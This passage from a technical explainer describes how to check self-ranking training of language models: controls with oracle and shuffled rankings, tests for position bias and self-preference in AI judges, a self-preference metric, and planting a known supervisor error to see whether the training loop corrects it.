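The judge should also compare each pair in both orders. In Panickssery and colleagues' tests, swapping the order reversed GPT-4's preference 25 per cent of the time and Llama 2's 89 per cent of the time. A judge from another model family can still make the same mistakes as the student, so checking against correct answers is the better test wherever they exist.

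#### Controls for the ranking

For the controls, the developer trains four copies of the student on the same sampled answers, with the same number of pairs and the same β, and varies only the ranking. One copy uses the student's own ranking and another uses an oracle's, as in Ye and colleagues' test. A third uses randomly shuffled labels, and a fourth uses only the weak supervisor's ranking.

If even the oracle doesn't help, the problem lies in the answers or the training settings. Shuffled labels contain no information about quality, so any gain from them must come from something else, such as an added SFT term that teaches the answer format. If the supervisor's ranking works as well as the student's, there is no evidence that self-ranking has added anything.

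Each control needs more than one training run, because small differences between single runs could be due to chance. If repeating every control would take too much compute, the shuffled and oracle rankings should take priority, since they show how much of the gain depends on correct ranking.

### When there are no correct answers

Some checks work without correct answers. Researchers can test whether authorship or length predicts the labels, and whether reversing the order of the answers or rewriting their style changes the labels. These checks can expose a bad ranking, but passing them doesn't show that the ranking is right.

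Several judges can also reveal self-preference. *K-Bench* compares how a judge scores its own model and others with how its peers score them:

$$SP_j = (\bar s_{j\to j} - \bar s_{j\to \text{others}}) - (\bar s_{\text{peers}\to j} - \bar s_{\text{peers}\to \text{others}})$$

Here $\bar s_{a \to b}$ is the average score that $a$ gives $b$. Suppose a judge gives itself 8 and others 6, while its peers give it 7 and the others 6.5. The judge rates itself 2 points above the others and its peers rate it 0.5 above them, so its self-preference is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points. This calculation removes the effect of a judge's general strictness and, if the peers are reliable, of real differences in quality. *K-Bench* found a value of 0.83 for gpt-5.6-sol, about twice the gap between the benchmark's two highest-ranked models, and 0.11 for grok-4.5. If a student's self-preference rises after a training round,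 part of its apparent improvement is probably only in its own ratings.

A judge can appear to favour its own answers when measured by rank but not by score. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, all eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places. One judge, Terra, gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges gave them, yet ranked them above 93.7 per cent of competing answers. A strict judge can give its own answers low scores and other answers even lower ones, so checking both scores and ranks is safer.

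For open-ended tasks, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses the majority vote of three unrelated models as its standard of quality. This prevents any of them from judging its own text, but it can't remove a mistake that all three make. Chen and colleagues point out that many open-ended tasks have parts that can be checked, such as the factual claims in an essay, even if nobody can prove that the essay is persuasive. They suggest concentrating human review on difficult cases and on tasks where the judge is known to do badly. Human review should also include a smaller random sample, since a confident judge may not flag its errors as difficult.

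A developer could also test the loop by planting a known mistake. They could train a weak supervisor to ignore the word "twice" in problems with known answers, then run the whole loop without using those answers. Comparing the strong model's answers with the known ones afterwards would show whether the loop removes that kind of error. Success would be encouraging, but consistently misreading one word may be easier to correct than the supervisor's false belief about a difficult subject.

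Agreement with the supervisor is also easy to track without correct answers, but it is hard to interpret. If the student agrees less often after a round, it may have dropped the supervisor's mistakes or forgotten things the supervisor had right. Experts could help tell these apart by checking a random sample of the answers that changed. Checking a separate sample of unchanged answers is just as important, because they include inherited errors that survived the round.
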